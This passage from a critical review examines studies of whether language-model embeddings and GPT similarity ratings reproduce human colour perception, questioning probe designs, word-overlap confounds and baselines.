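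The difficulty arises because the chips have no words of their own to embed. Abdou and colleagues gave each chip the average embedding of the terms that the 51 participants had used for it. If 40 people called a chip "blue" and 11 called it "green", its embedding is 40/51 of the "blue" embedding plus 11/51 of the "green" embedding. The probe's input therefore includes human naming data, which depends on how the chips look to people.

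To see how much this matters, write p(i,w) for the share of people who gave chip i the name w, and e(w) for the embedding of that word. The embedding of the chip is

x(i) = Σ p(i,w) e(w), summed over the 18 words.

The probe multiplies this by its table of weights W, and the prediction for the chip is

x(i)W = Σ p(i,w) v(w), where v(w) = e(w)W.

The probe assigns each word w a position v(w) in CIELAB. Its prediction for a chip is the average of the positions of the chip's names, weighted by how often people used each name. If the probe puts "blue" at −5 on the green-red axis and "green" at −45, it predicts 40/51 × (−5) + 11/51 × (−45) ≈ −13.6 for the chip in the example. This is a greenish blue, which is about right.

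This calculation does not require the embeddings of "blue" and "green" to contain any information about colour. The probe can map the 18 words to any 18 positions as long as none of their embeddings is a weighted sum of the others. Eighteen lists of a thousand random numbers virtually always meet this condition. If BERT's embeddings also meet it, the probe can make exactly the same set of predictions from them as from random ones, and without a penalty on its weights it would get exactly the same score from both.

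Abdou and colleagues penalised the probe's weights, which can create differences in score between embeddings. The penalty favours embeddings that the probe can map to suitable positions with few, small weights, and an embedding that reflects perceptual structure may well allow this. The gap between 0.72 for fastText and 0.78 for ELECTRA could therefore reflect how well each model captures perceptual structure. It could also result from the number of values in an embedding or their typical size, since larger values need smaller weights.

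The shuffled control doesn't expose the problem, because shuffling separates the CIELAB coordinates from the names as well as from the embeddings. A chip that most people called "blue" may now have the coordinates of a brown one, so even a perfect record of how people named the chips would be useless for predicting the coordinates. The control score would drop for random word vectors just as it does for BERT, and selectivity would be high for both.

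A suitable control would keep the chips, their names and their coordinates the same and change only the word embeddings. One could replace the embeddings with random vectors, or shuffle them among the words so that "blue" gets the embedding of "brown" and "brown" gets that of "pink". Abdou and colleagues report no such control, and no later study appears to have run one. The claim that random vectors would score well is therefore an inference from the design, and their actual score is unknown.

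Their own results point the same way, though. The counts with a window of two words have a correlation of only 0.11 with CIELAB, which isn't significant, yet their selectivity is 0.70. For RoBERTa with the word alone, the correlation averages 0.02 over layers, while selectivity averages 0.73 and hardly varies between layers. Across thirteen rows of a table, the correlation ranges from 0.11 to 0.33 but selectivity only from 0.70 to 0.78. This suggests that selectivity reflects something all the rows share, and they all share the naming data. The probe could still be finding structure that plain distances hide in any one representation, but that explains the narrow range of selectivity less naturally.

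The same reasoning applies to Abdou and colleagues' conclusion that a small part of the embedding is enough for the probe. They examined which of the numbers in an embedding the probe relied on, and found that 30 to 40 dimensions could explain about 0.7 of the variance in the chips' coordinates. But mixtures of 18 embeddings, with shares that add up to one, can vary in at most 17 independent directions, however long the embeddings are, so a compact colour subspace is almost guaranteed with so few words.

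Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, declined to use this kind of regression because it distorts distances and "easily overfits with only 20 samples". Their concern about overfitting is right in substance, because the 330 chip embeddings are mixtures of only 18 word embeddings, though taken literally it overlooks that the probe had 330 chips to learn from and was scored on unseen ones. Holding out a sixth of the chips tests whether the probe has memorised individual chips, but not whether it has memorised a position for each word, because the test chips are made of the same words as the training chips.

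A stricter test would hold out a word, for example by fitting the probe without any chip that people called "purple" and then checking where it places the embedding of "purple". Random vectors could do no better than chance on this test, so a position between red and blue would be evidence that the information came from the text. The drawback, which Huh and colleagues describe, is that 17 words are very few examples for a probe that can use a thousand dimensions.

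### Warm and cool colours

Abdou and colleagues were most interested in their finding that warm colours, on average, fitted CIELAB better than cool ones. They connected this with a result in *Color naming across languages reflects color use* (Gibson, Futrell and colleagues, 2017) about how efficiently people communicate colours.

Gibson and colleagues imagine a speaker who has one colour chip in mind and names it, and a listener who has to work out which chip it is. The harder this is on average, the higher the chip's surprisal:

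S(c) = Σ P(w|c) log [1 / P(c|w)], summed over the words w.

P(w|c) is the probability that a speaker uses word w for chip c, and P(c|w) is the probability that a listener who hears w will think of c. If everyone uses one word for a group of k chips and for no others, P(c|w) is 1/k and the surprisal of each chip is log₂ k bits, which is 2 bits for a word that covers 4 chips and 4 bits for a word that covers 16.

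Gibson and colleagues collected names for 80 chips from English speakers near Boston, Spanish speakers in Bolivia, and the Tsimane', an Amazonian people who farm, hunt and forage. The Tsimane' had the highest surprisal, 4.88 bits against 3.80 for English, because they varied more in their choice of words. But in all three groups, reds, pinks, oranges, yellows and browns had lower surprisal than blues and greens, and the same held throughout the 110 languages of the World Color Survey. Gibson and colleagues attribute this to what people need to talk about. In a large collection of photographs, they found that objects tended to have warm colours and backgrounds cool ones.

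The naming data alone could produce the warm-cool difference in the probe's results, so the difference doesn't show that the language model places warm colours more accurately. It may still do so if people have more occasion to speak precisely about warm colours and text therefore contains better information about them.

To score each chip, Abdou and colleagues ranked all the chips by their distance from the position the probe predicted and recorded the rank of the correct chip. Suppose everyone calls 60 chips "green" and 10 chips "red" (the numbers are invented). The 60 green chips all have the same embedding, so the probe has to predict the same position for each of them. At best, they fill the first 60 places in the ranking, and their average rank is 30.5. For the 10 red chips, the best possible average is 5.5. The surprisal is log₂ 60, or 5.9 bits, for a green chip and log₂ 10, or 3.3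 bits, for a red one. A word that covers many chips therefore raises both the surprisal and the probe's error, even if the embeddings are random.

*Do we feel colours?*, a review of research on colour and emotion, reports that each cool colour category covers a larger perceptual area than each warm one, and cites an estimate that green and blue together take up half of colour space. The chips that most people called green or blue were the ones that Abdou and colleagues' probe ranked worst. People name colours less uniformly than in the example, so chips near the edge of a category get their own embeddings, but the effect is in the same direction.

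This criticism does not apply to the distance test, because the naming data there affects only the CIELAB centroids, not the embeddings. Its evidence for a warm advantage is less clear. Abdou and colleagues single out orange, purple and violet for their high correlations. Orange is warm by any definition. Purple counts as warm in *Do we feel colours?* but is missing from Gibson and colleagues' list of warm colours, and violet is presumably just as doubtful. With 18 words, the result can depend on how one divides warm colours from cool ones. Rerunning the probe with random word vectors would show how much of the warm-cool difference is left for text to explain.

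### A repetition with 20 words

Huh and colleagues repeated the distance comparison without the probe. They write that they followed the same filtering procedure exactly, but they ended up with 20 words where Abdou and colleagues report 18. Huh and colleagues don't say which two are extra. One may be teal, which isn't among the 18 but had high agreement among some speakers in Lindsey and Brown's study. Two more words raise the number of pairs from 153 to 190, so about a fifth of the pairs in the larger set would be new.

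Huh and colleagues also replaced the sentences with three that name no object, such as one stating that "this color is" red, and found them more effective. They thought that the names of objects may introduce colour biases even when the objects come in many colours. Every colour word had appeared with the same objects in the earlier sentences, so such a bias would have to arise from particular combinations. For example, a fan is more often white than violet, and a model might treat sentences about white and violet fans differently for that reason.

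Huh and colleagues took embeddings of the 20 colour words from RoBERTa and from a version of it with additional training on whole sentences. They computed the distances between the words and used multidimensional scaling to turn these into three-dimensional maps. They rotated, scaled and, where necessary, flipped the maps to fit CIELAB, then printed them next to it, together with a map derived from the colours of neighbouring pixels in photographs. The maps from text show a broadly similar arrangement to CIELAB, but this is weaker evidence than a correlation because they judged the resemblance by eye and gave no score for it.

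They also describe the earlier study as having found that colour distances in language models "closely mirror human perception". That is too generous, because in context the best layer of the best model agreed with CIELAB on 63% of comparisons. The experiment makes it likely that text contains some information about which colours are alike, but a word-embedding model that predates BERT recovers about as much of it. Later work, including *Perceptual Structure in the absence of grounding* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2023), used newer models and many more colour descriptions, which eases the shortage of words that limits every result here.

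## Colour descriptions in newer text-only models, layer by layer

People often describe colours with more than one word, such as "dark green" or "mustard yellow", or make up a description on the spot. Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2023), in *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs*, tested language models on 953,522 English colour descriptions from ColorNames, a website where anyone can pick a colour and name it. The descriptions include "NYC taxis", "matcha with too much milk" and "true form of sadness".

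### Plain and fanciful descriptions

Loyola and colleagues wanted to know whether the match with colour space holds when descriptions become less literal. They rated each description for concreteness, using a published list of words scored from 1 to 5, and for subjectivity, using a rule-based program that scores from 0 to 1. "Red pine brown" has a concreteness of 4.3 and "mysterious skyscape" 1.9. The subjectivity scores are cruder. "Mathematically perfect purple" gets the maximum of 1.0, presumably because of the word "perfect", although its colour is fairly clear.

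They then fitted a linear probe from the embeddings to colour coordinates, much as Abdou and colleagues had done. They did this for the language models BERT, RoBERTa and T5, and for fastText. The fit was poor overall and worsened as subjectivity rose. fastText was again highly competitive with the newer models.

Loyola and colleagues contrast this with the good fit in the 2021 study and suggest that abstract and subjective descriptions may require grounding. The contrast is misleading because the 2021 probe received human naming data as part of its input. A fairer comparison is within ColorNames, where about 43% of the descriptions contain a colour word. BERT's probe scored 0.401 on those and only slightly lower, 0.381, on the rest, probably because nouns such as "tomato" and "banana" also indicate a colour.

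The decline with subjectivity is harder to dismiss, but it need not be a failing of the models. Each description comes with the colour that one user chose for it, and another user might picture "true form of sadness" differently. *The Shades of Meaning*, a 2024 Stanford student project by Xu and Chung, gives a rough idea of how hard such a task can be for people. The two students picked colours for ten names drawn at random from a different collection. One student's choices accounted for 56% of the variance in the true colour values, while the other's did slightly worse than picking the average colour every time. Ten names is a very small sample, but without human scores on the ColorNames descriptions, we cannot tell how good a fit a model could have achieved.

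The subject of a description also affects its embedding. Loyola and colleagues sorted the descriptions of the yellow colours into 22 groups by meaning and tested three of the groups separately and together. The second row of the table is for a different task, explained below.

| | Taxis | Sun | Bananas | Taxis and sun | Taxis and bananas | Sun and bananas | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
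| Fit to colour space | 0.529 | 0.811 | 0.737 | 0.503 | 0.413 | 0.447 | 0.453 |
| Comparatives | 0.770 | 0.797 | 0.881 | 0.735 | 0.801 | 0.693 | 0.681 |

The fit is better within each group than in any mixture of groups. Descriptions of bananas are all about the same kind of object, so the differences between their embeddings can reflect the shade. People write very different things about a taxi and a banana, even if both are the same yellow.

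### Darker and lighter

In the second task, the model compared colours instead of producing colour coordinates. Loyola and colleagues gave it a few completed comparisons, such as "rotten meat red is darker than ripe red pepper", then a new pair of descriptions with the comparative hidden. The model ranked the possible words for the gap. The correct answers came from an earlier data set of colour pairs by Winn and Muresan, which used 81 comparatives.

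The score is the mean reciprocal rank, an average in which a correct answer counts as 1 in first place, 1/2 in second, 1/3 in third, and so on. For the yellow descriptions the score was between 0.68 and 0.88, and in the full data it varied little with subjectivity. Loyola and colleagues infer that language models learn relations between colour descriptions from text but cannot translate them into positions in colour space.

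The scores may depend less on knowledge of colour than this implies. If "darker" were the right answer half the time and "lighter" a third of the time (the numbers are invented), a program that always ranked "darker" first and "lighter" second would score at least 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 0.67 without reading the descriptions. Loyola and colleagues report no such baseline. The wording of some descriptions also reveals the answer, as when "lighter" is the right answer for "light forest greenish" compared with "dead field green".

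In *ColorRef*, Loyola, Hoyos-Idrobo and colleagues (2026) later separated the direction of a comparison from its size. They gave the language model Qwen3-14B a colour, asked for a change such as "somewhat more red", and measured how far the colour moved. The median movement towards red was 1.1 CIELAB units for "a little", 6.8 for "somewhat" and 76.3 for "much". The order is right, but the movement for "much" is huge, since black and white are only 100 units apart. If the intended colour is 24 units redder than the original, a movement of 76.3 overshoots it by 52.3, so the new colour is more than twice as far from the intended one as the original was.

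In the main game of *ColorRef*, the first guesses for 1,000 ColorNames descriptions missed the recorded colour by 42 units on average. Some of this error must come from vague descriptions, such as "true form of sadness". Vague descriptions do not explain the errors in step size, because the model received the exact starting colour. A model can therefore identify the darker of two colours without having a usable scale of distances.

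### Alignment from the input to the output

In another 2026 study, Loyola and colleagues examined causal language models, which learn by predicting the next word and include most current chatbots. They tested five text-only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, along with PaliGemma2-3B, which had also learned from images. They used three data sets: 8,521 mostly plain colour descriptions in ten languages, 21,364 more inventive ones from ColorNames in six languages, and 122 Munsell chips.

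A model splits a description into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, Loyola and colleagues averaged the token embeddings to get one embedding for the description. They then used kernel alignment (CKA) to compare the distances between these embeddings with the distances between the corresponding colours in CIELAB.

On both sets of descriptions, alignment peaked between layers 0 and 6 and fell by about 80% by the output. It was higher for the Munsell chips and persisted through more layers. Since CKA tends to be higher for small data sets, Loyola and colleagues also drew five random samples of 122 English descriptions, which removed much of the difference in alignment. The table gives the averages for these samples. Its last two columns come from a separate analysis of English descriptions with and without a basic colour term.

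| Model | Peak | Layer of peak | Output | Peak, with basic colour term | Peak, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.257 | 1.0 | 0.091 | 0.408 | 0.098 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.254 | 4.4 | 0.169 | 0.403 | 0.097 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.240 | 0.0 | 0.140 | 0.356 | 0.090 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.242 | 0.0 | 0.103 | 0.374 | 0.090 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.202 | 0.0 | 0.079 | 0.310 | 0.072 |

In the small samples, alignment falls by a third to two thirds instead of 80%. The true fall may be larger, because chance contributes more to CKA in a sample of 122 and could account for part of the score remaining at the output.

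Loyola and colleagues attribute the pattern to the different functions of early and later layers. Early layers collect information about which words occur together, as in "sky blue" and "blood red", and these pairings happen to reflect how things look. Later layers prepare the prediction of the next word, and similarity between colours is of little use for that.

### Words in common

This explanation fits badly with where the scores peak. Layer 0 is a lookup table that assigns every token a fixed embedding before the network computes anything. In Llama, Mistral and Qwen, all five samples matched CIELAB best at this layer, and the network's later processing only lowered the score.

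Shared words could produce a match at layer 0 even if the embeddings contained no information about colour. For example, suppose the four words in "dark green", "light green", "dark red" and "light red" had random embeddings of the same length. The cosine similarity between any two different words would be about 0, because random embeddings in thousands of dimensions are almost exactly at right angles. If each description were represented by the average of its two words, descriptions with one word in common would have a similarity of about 1/2, and those with none would have a similarity of about 0.

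In colour space, the four colours form roughly a rectangle, with lightness along one side and hue along the other. "Dark green" and "light red" differ in both, so they sit at opposite corners, further apart than pairs that differ in only one. The random embeddings reproduce this pattern, so it reflects how English speakers combine words to describe colours and isn't evidence of what the model has learned.

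Word overlap is an inferred explanation for the peaks at layer 0, and nobody seems to have measured its effect. Loyola and colleagues shuffled the data, tried random data and compared several ways of combining tokens, but none of the controls they list isolates the effect of shared words. An easy control would be to assign each token a random embedding, average the tokens as before, and see how much of the 0.20 to 0.26 remains.

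Descriptions with a basic colour term, such as "bright red", reached 0.31 to 0.41, while those without one, such as "dull teal", reached only 0.07 to 0.10. Loyola and colleagues think that basic terms tie a description to a familiar region of colour space. But word overlap could also explain the higher scores, because descriptions that draw on the same eleven basic terms have more words in common.

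The position of the peaks suggests that the match comes from overlap in the words people use. When descriptions include a basic colour term, every model peaks at layer 0 or 1. When they don't, the two Gemma models peak at layers 3 and 6, Qwen at layer 3 and Mistral at layer 27. If shared words create the match at layer 0, removing the most widely shared ones should leave a weaker match that depends more on the network's computation. The evidence is thin, though, because scores below 0.1 may hardly differ from layer to layer, and the Gemma-2-2B results rest on only 27 descriptions of each kind.

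Another hint comes from a test in which Loyola and colleagues kept only the last token of each description. Qwen's score at layer 0 rose from 0.19 to 0.23. At that layer, all descriptions that end in the token "green" have the same embedding, so the identity of the last token is enough to match the model's usual peak score. Mistral scored only 0.04 under the same conditions. Loyola and colleagues suspect that token position or prompt format had an effect, and they consider the last token an unreliable choice.

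Xu and Chung's student project provides the missing comparison with older methods. They fitted a linear probe to predict RGB values from the embeddings of 2,054 colour names, and tested it on names it had not seen. GloVe, a 2014 model that gives each word a fixed embedding, explained 59.5% of the variance. Mistral-7B explained 59.7% when a sentence provided context, and the much larger Llama-3-70B explained 62.6%, about 3 percentage points more than GloVe. Xu and Chung took all the language-model embeddings from the last layer, where Loyola and colleagues found the weakest alignment, so an earlier layer might have done better.

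### Agreement across languages

The other half of the 2026 study compares languages. Loyola and colleagues took descriptions of the same colours in two languages, computed a similarity matrix for each language, and used CKA to measure how closely the two matrices agreed. A high score means that colours the model places close together in one language, such as "red" and "orange" in English, also tend to be close together in the other, such as Korean or Polish.

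| Model | Layer 0 | Middle layer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.599 | 0.437 | 0.302 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.622 | 0.127 | 0.467 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 0.557 | 0.541 | 0.338 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 0.568 | 0.558 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.663 | 0.503 | 0.479 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.617 | 0.281 | 0.289 |

These scores are well above the score of about 0.2 for alignment with CIELAB. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the colour geometry language models learn is partly shared across languages, but comes from how people name colours and only weakly reflects how colours look. They present this as a limit on the convergence hypothesis, since different languages can lead to the same layout even when it isn't perceptual.

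Comparing the two kinds of score is risky because the chance level of CKA is much higher between two sets of embeddings than between embeddings and a colour space. Random points in thousands of dimensions are all about equally far apart. With the bandwidth set to the median distance, the off-diagonal entries of each similarity matrix are all about exp(−1/2) = 0.61 and the diagonal entries are 1, so the two matrices are almost identical whatever colours the descriptions refer to.

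Real embeddings are less evenly spread than random points, so the chance level for two languages must be below 1, but it could be well above 0. Some languages also have few descriptions, with only 164 in Portuguese and 200 in Russian. Shuffling the colours in one language and recomputing the score would show how much of the agreement exceeds chance. Loyola and colleagues report that shuffled data score near zero against CIELAB, but they give no such result for pairs of languages.

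Shared words could also account for the agreement between languages at layer 0. Spanish speakers say *verde oscuro* where English speakers say "dark green", so descriptions that share words in one language will often share them in the other. This would be a real similarity between the languages, and it fits the conclusion that the common geometry comes from naming, but the model would not need to have learned anything about colour in either language.

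Comparing PaliGemma2 with Gemma-2-2B, the model it builds on, could in principle show whether training on images changes the geometry of colour words. The two models have similar levels of agreement across languages, although PaliGemma2's is higher in the middle layer (0.541 against 0.437). Their alignment with CIELAB would be a more interesting comparison, but PaliGemma2 is missing from all the tables of alignment scores.

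### Effective rank and colour tasks

Loyola and colleagues connect the decline in both scores to effective rank, a measure of how many independent directions the embeddings use. Each singular value of the embedding table describes how far the embeddings extend along one direction, and dividing it by the sum of all the singular values gives that direction's share. The entropy of the shares, calculated as for the grammatical roles of colour words, is highest when the shares are equal. With four directions, equal shares give an entropy of log 4, or 1.39, while shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give only 0.17.

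Across a model's layers, effective rank correlated with the colour measures at between 0.76 and nearly 1. Loyola and colleagues take this to mean that late layers compress the embeddings into fewer directions and lose finer distinctions, including those between colours. Compression may well play a part, but correlation across layers is weak evidence for it, since any two quantities that decline with depth will correlate. Effective rank can also be low because values along a few directions have grown very large, which lowers CKA even if the embeddings keep all their colour information. For agreement between languages, part of the correlation may come from the measure itself, because embeddings that spread over many directions have more equal distances and so score higher by chance.

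Linear probes, by contrast, separated warm from cool colours accurately in the early layers. They reached 96.7% at layer 6 of Mistral, 95.0% at layer 4 of Llama and 90.8% at layer 2 of Qwen, where guessing gives 50%. The embeddings therefore contain information about hue, but their geometry is only weakly perceptual because most of the distance between two descriptions comes from other things. Accuracy declined in later layers, which suggests that some of the information is lost or becomes harder to extract.

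The claim that alignment predicts performance on such tasks has much less support. Loyola and colleagues write that Mistral's accuracy is highest where its alignment peaks, but in their tables for English descriptions, that peak is at layer 0. They also computed 120 correlations between alignment measures and task accuracy. Of these, 15 (12.5%) were significant, while chance alone would produce about 6.

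The highlighted example, for Llama, is a correlation of 0.70 with a p-value of 0.035, which implies a sample of only about nine layers. If alignment and accuracy were unrelated, nine layers would give an average absolute correlation of about 0.29. The average over all 120 correlations was 0.38. Neighbouring layers also resemble each other, so they are not independent observations. The data are compatible with a modest relationship between alignment and accuracy, but they are not a reliable guide to choosing a layer.

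### Hue circles and colour codes

In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) looked directly for the shape that colours form instead of scoring the whole table of distances. They embedded colour names from a large online survey with one of OpenAI's text-embedding models. They removed pale and greyish colours, names of fruits and gemstones, and some outliers, then reduced the 3,072 dimensions to the three with the most variation. The names formed a loop that ran from red through purple, blue, green, yellow and orange back to red.

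This result shows hue order, the second grade of match. Modell and colleagues also tested whether distances along the loop were proportional to differences in hue. They found this plausible for the days of the year, with a correlation of 0.97, but only "weakly plausible" for colours. Word overlap could again have contributed to the match, since a name such as "blue green" shares a word with each of its neighbours.

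Colour codes avoid this problem because they contain no colour words. A hex code such as #9B081A gives the amounts of red, green and blue as three two-character numbers. Language models have had some ability to read numerical colour codes for years. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes a 2022 experiment in which Patel and Pavlick showed a GPT model 60 pairs of codes and names from one part of the spectrum, then tested it on another part. The right name was among the model's top three answers 34% of the time, against 13% by chance.

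Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, put hex codes into a short prompt and took the embedding of the last token at every layer of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They compared the distances between embeddings with human similarity judgments instead of CIELAB. The match was weak in the first layers, peaked in the early to middle layers and faded towards the output, though in Qwen-3-4B it recovered briefly before fading. A map of Llama-3-8B's embeddings from the early to middle layers showed a clear colour circle.

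Here the network's computation does seem to build the geometry. The last token contains at most part of the code, so the model has to combine it with the rest. But the resulting geometry may depend little on colour language. Asked to describe #9B081A, the models produced "dark red" and "maroon", but also "60% red, 3% green, 10% blue", which is almost exactly what the code specifies. A model that decodes the amounts of red, green and blue already has a rough colour space, because RGB distances resemble human judgments to some extent. To test for anything more perceptual, Singh and Chopra would have to compare the embeddings with the human judgments while holding RGB distance constant.

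None of these results shows that a model uses the layout. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, tested whether one does by intervening in the network. At layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, they found colours arranged on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it and lightness as a second dimension. They computed the average embedding for different values of a concept and gradually moved the model's internal state from one average to another. As they did this, the model's predictions for the colour name of a hex code changed smoothly.

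This is causal evidence, from a layer well past the middle of the network, that the arrangement affects the model's output. Loyola and colleagues found the best alignment for the same model at layer 0. The two results are compatible if colour occupies a few directions that account for little of the distance between ordinary descriptions. Bhalla and colleagues used inputs that differed mainly in colour, so those directions stood out. They did not score the surface against CIELAB or human ratings, so it is unclear whether its distances match perception as well as its ordering does.

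## Similarity judgments elicited from GPT models

Researchers can also study a model's colour geometry by asking it to rate how similar two colours are on a fixed scale. They repeat the question for every pair of colours and enter the ratings in a similarity matrix, much as Ekman did with his participants' ratings. This avoids the choices of layer and token that complicate work on embeddings. It also works with commercial models such as OpenAI's GPT series, whose internal representations outsiders generally cannot inspect.

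*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) presents the method as an adaptation from cognitive psychology and mentions an old controversy about it. Tversky argued in 1977 that human similarity judgments violate the axioms of distance. One of these is symmetry, which requires the distance from A to B to equal the distance from B to A, but people may judge A to be more like B than B is like A. A matrix with one number per pair leaves out such differences, whether the judgments come from people or models.

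### Fourteen colours and three examples

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) compared GPT models with people on colour, pitch, loudness, spoken consonants, taste and instrument timbre. For colour, they used Ekman's similarity ratings for 14 wavelengths. They converted the wavelengths to hex codes, had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate the similarity of each pair ten times, and averaged the answers.

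The full prompt is in the study's preprint (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023). It begins with the statement that people described pairs of colours using their hex codes, followed by the question of how similar the colours in each pair are on a scale from 0 to 1. Next come three example pairs with human ratings, then the pair for the model to rate. The last column of this table, which is not part of the prompt, gives the straight-line distance between the two codes, with red, green and blue each running from 0 to 255.

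| Example pair | Human rating | RGB distance |
|---|---|---|
| #ff5700 and #ff9b00 (two oranges) | 0.76 | 68 |
| #b3ff00 and #00ff61 (two greens) | 0.45 | 204 |
| #FF0000 and #00b2ff (red and light blue) | 0.02 | 402 |

The three examples in the prompt lie almost exactly on a straight line. The formula 0.92 − 0.00225 × distance gives 0.77, 0.46 and 0.02. A model that can do the arithmetic could therefore get a usable rule from the prompt alone, though there is no evidence that GPT-4 did so. Marjieh and colleagues ran controls for the choice of examples, and a later study got good results from GPT-4 without any examples.

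GPT-4's ratings had a Pearson correlation of 0.84 with Ekman's. The other two models' correlations were both above 0.6 and averaged 0.15 below GPT-4's. Multidimensional scaling of GPT-4's ratings produced the familiar colour wheel. For this map, Marjieh and colleagues interpolated between the original 14 colours to get a set of 23, which covers the circle more evenly. Ekman's data contain no ratings for the added colours, so the correlation uses only the original 14.

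The 95% interval around the correlation runs only from 0.84 to 0.85. Marjieh and colleagues calculated it by resampling the model's answers, not the colours, so the narrow interval shows that GPT-4 answers consistently. A different set of 14 colours might have shifted the correlation by much more.

GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text, but its lead over the other models was about as large for colour (0.15) as for pitch (0.16), taste (0.16) and consonants (0.14). If the images had taught it about colour, the lead should have been larger for colour than for the other senses, so Marjieh and colleagues attribute the lead to richer training on text. The argument is reasonable but indirect, because similar gains in different senses can have different causes.

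### Names, images and associations

To find out what GPT-4's ratings depended on, Marjieh and colleagues replaced the hex codes with other descriptions of the same colours.

| Input to GPT-4 | Correlation with Ekman's ratings |
|---|---|
| Hex codes | 0.84 |
| Colour names | 0.79 |
| Images of the two colours | 0.77 |
| Word associations | 0.53 |

GPT-4 did no better with images than with names or codes, although it rated each pair of images only once and without examples, which may have lowered its score. Marjieh and colleagues conclude that textual information is enough for accurate predictions and that the model does not need to calculate with hex codes.

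GPT-4 could still have calculated its similarity judgments from the colour names, by recalling an approximate hex code for each name and working from that. The names came from an online tool that finds a name for a hex code, and include "electric ultramarine", "guppie green" and "vivid gamboge". Such names presumably occur mostly in lists of colours, next to their codes.

Seventeen people in the UK looked at the colours and described them with tags, and GPT-4 rated how similar the lists of tags were. The correlation of 0.53 shows that such descriptions carry some of the geometry of human colour perception, but the tags may have included ordinary colour words.

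A second experiment tested how the models name colours. Marjieh and colleagues gave 103 English speakers, 51 Russian speakers and the GPT models the same 330 Munsell colours, as coloured squares for the people and as hex codes for the models. Each chose from 15 names. The adjusted Rand index measures how closely two groupings of the colours agree, with 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for random ones. Against the English speakers, GPT-3 scored 0.39, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50 and GPT-4 scored 0.59. Lindsey and Brown's American participants scored about 0.75, so the models fell well short of the agreement between the two groups of people. GPT-4 notably overused turquoise, which was its most frequent name for 46 colours but people's for only 15.

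The language of the prompt also changed the colour names. Russian has separate basic words for darker and lighter blue, *sinij* and *goluboj*. When prompted in Russian, GPT-4 used *sinij* for 18 colours and *goluboj* for 33, compared with 29 and 26 for the Russian speakers. GPT-3.5 made a similar distinction, which suggests that a model can learn it without images.

Marjieh and colleagues repeated both tasks with CIELAB coordinates instead of hex codes. GPT-4's similarity ratings remained accurate, but its naming got worse. They attribute the decline to training data, since web pages contain many hex codes. The result also fits the suspicion that the similarity ratings involve calculation. Subtracting two colours' CIELAB coordinates gives an estimate of how different they are without any knowledge of what either looks like, but naming a colour requires knowing which region of the space its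 coordinates lie in.

### Ninety-three colours

A correlation of 0.84 is hard to interpret without knowing how well a simple formula would do, and it can arise from agreement on broad colour categories alone. Kawakita and colleagues addressed both problems by using more colours, four comparison matrices and the unsupervised alignment described earlier, which pairs colours using only the distances between them.

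Kawakita and colleagues used ratings from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness, identified by an online version of a standard test. Participants rated pairs from a set of 93 colours on a scale from 0 (very similar) to 7 (very different), and the researchers averaged the ratings within each group. They then had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate each of the 4,278 pairs five times on the same scale, with the colours given as hex codes, and averaged those ratings too. The prompt explained the scale but gave no examples.

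The two baselines were CIEDE2000, a colour-difference formula for CIELAB, and straight-line distance in RGB. The table compares each matrix with the one from the people with typical colour vision. Its last column gives the matching rate as a number of colours.

| Compared with typical viewers | Spearman correlation | Matching rate | Colours matched, of 93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% | 85 |
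| CIELAB | 0.71 | 4.3% | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% | 11 |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% | 5 |
| Colour-blind viewers | 0.57 | 7.5% | 7 |
| Random pairing | 0 | 1.08% | 1 |

GPT-4's result establishes identification, since the method paired all but eight colours correctly. No comparable result exists for the embeddings in the previous two sections.

CIELAB has the higher correlation, but GPT-3.5 has the higher matching rate, with 11 matches to 4. That lead may be too small to matter, because small changes in a layout can sharply change the rate. The incorrect pairings provide better evidence. GPT-3.5's mismatched colours were mostly paired with similar ones, so its pairing was still roughly right. The CIELAB pairing showed no such pattern, and similar colours ended up far apart in the aligned maps.

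GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differ less in correlation (0.62 against 0.77) than in matching rate (11 against 85). The matching rate doesn't count near misses, so many of them can become matches at once when a model's errors become smaller than the gaps between neighbouring colours. The difference in matching rate therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4's layout is eight times as accurate.

The colour-blind participants served as another control. Their ratings correlated with GPT-4's at 0.67, but the alignment matched only one colour. GPT-4 thus predicts the similarity judgments of people with typical colour vision rather than a pattern common to everyone who rates colours.

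### The hex-code objection

The models in these experiments received each colour as a hex code, which gives its RGB coordinates and so its position in a three-dimensional space. They had to turn two positions into a similarity rating. Doing this well requires some knowledge of human colour perception, but the models need not have learned it from how people use words such as "red" and "orange".

Kawakita and colleagues included the RGB and CIELAB baselines to meet this objection. If GPT-4 had just calculated either distance, its ratings would have matched people's as poorly as those distances did. They conclude that the GPT ratings don't simply reflect RGB or CIELAB and must draw on something learned from text, or from text and images for GPT-4. This is a strong reply for those two formulas, but it doesn't rule out others.

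A formula could use the same coordinates and still resemble human ratings more closely. People rating colours from 0 to 7 may, like Ekman's participants, distinguish little between large differences, whereas CIELAB distances keep growing. Replacing each distance D with 1 − exp(−D/20), then rescaling so that a distance of 100 becomes 1, would compress the large differences and give small ones more weight. Distances of 60 and 100 would change from 0.60 and 1.00 on a linear scale to 0.96 and 1.00, while distances of 10 and 20 would change from 0.10 and 0.20 to 0.40 and 0.64.

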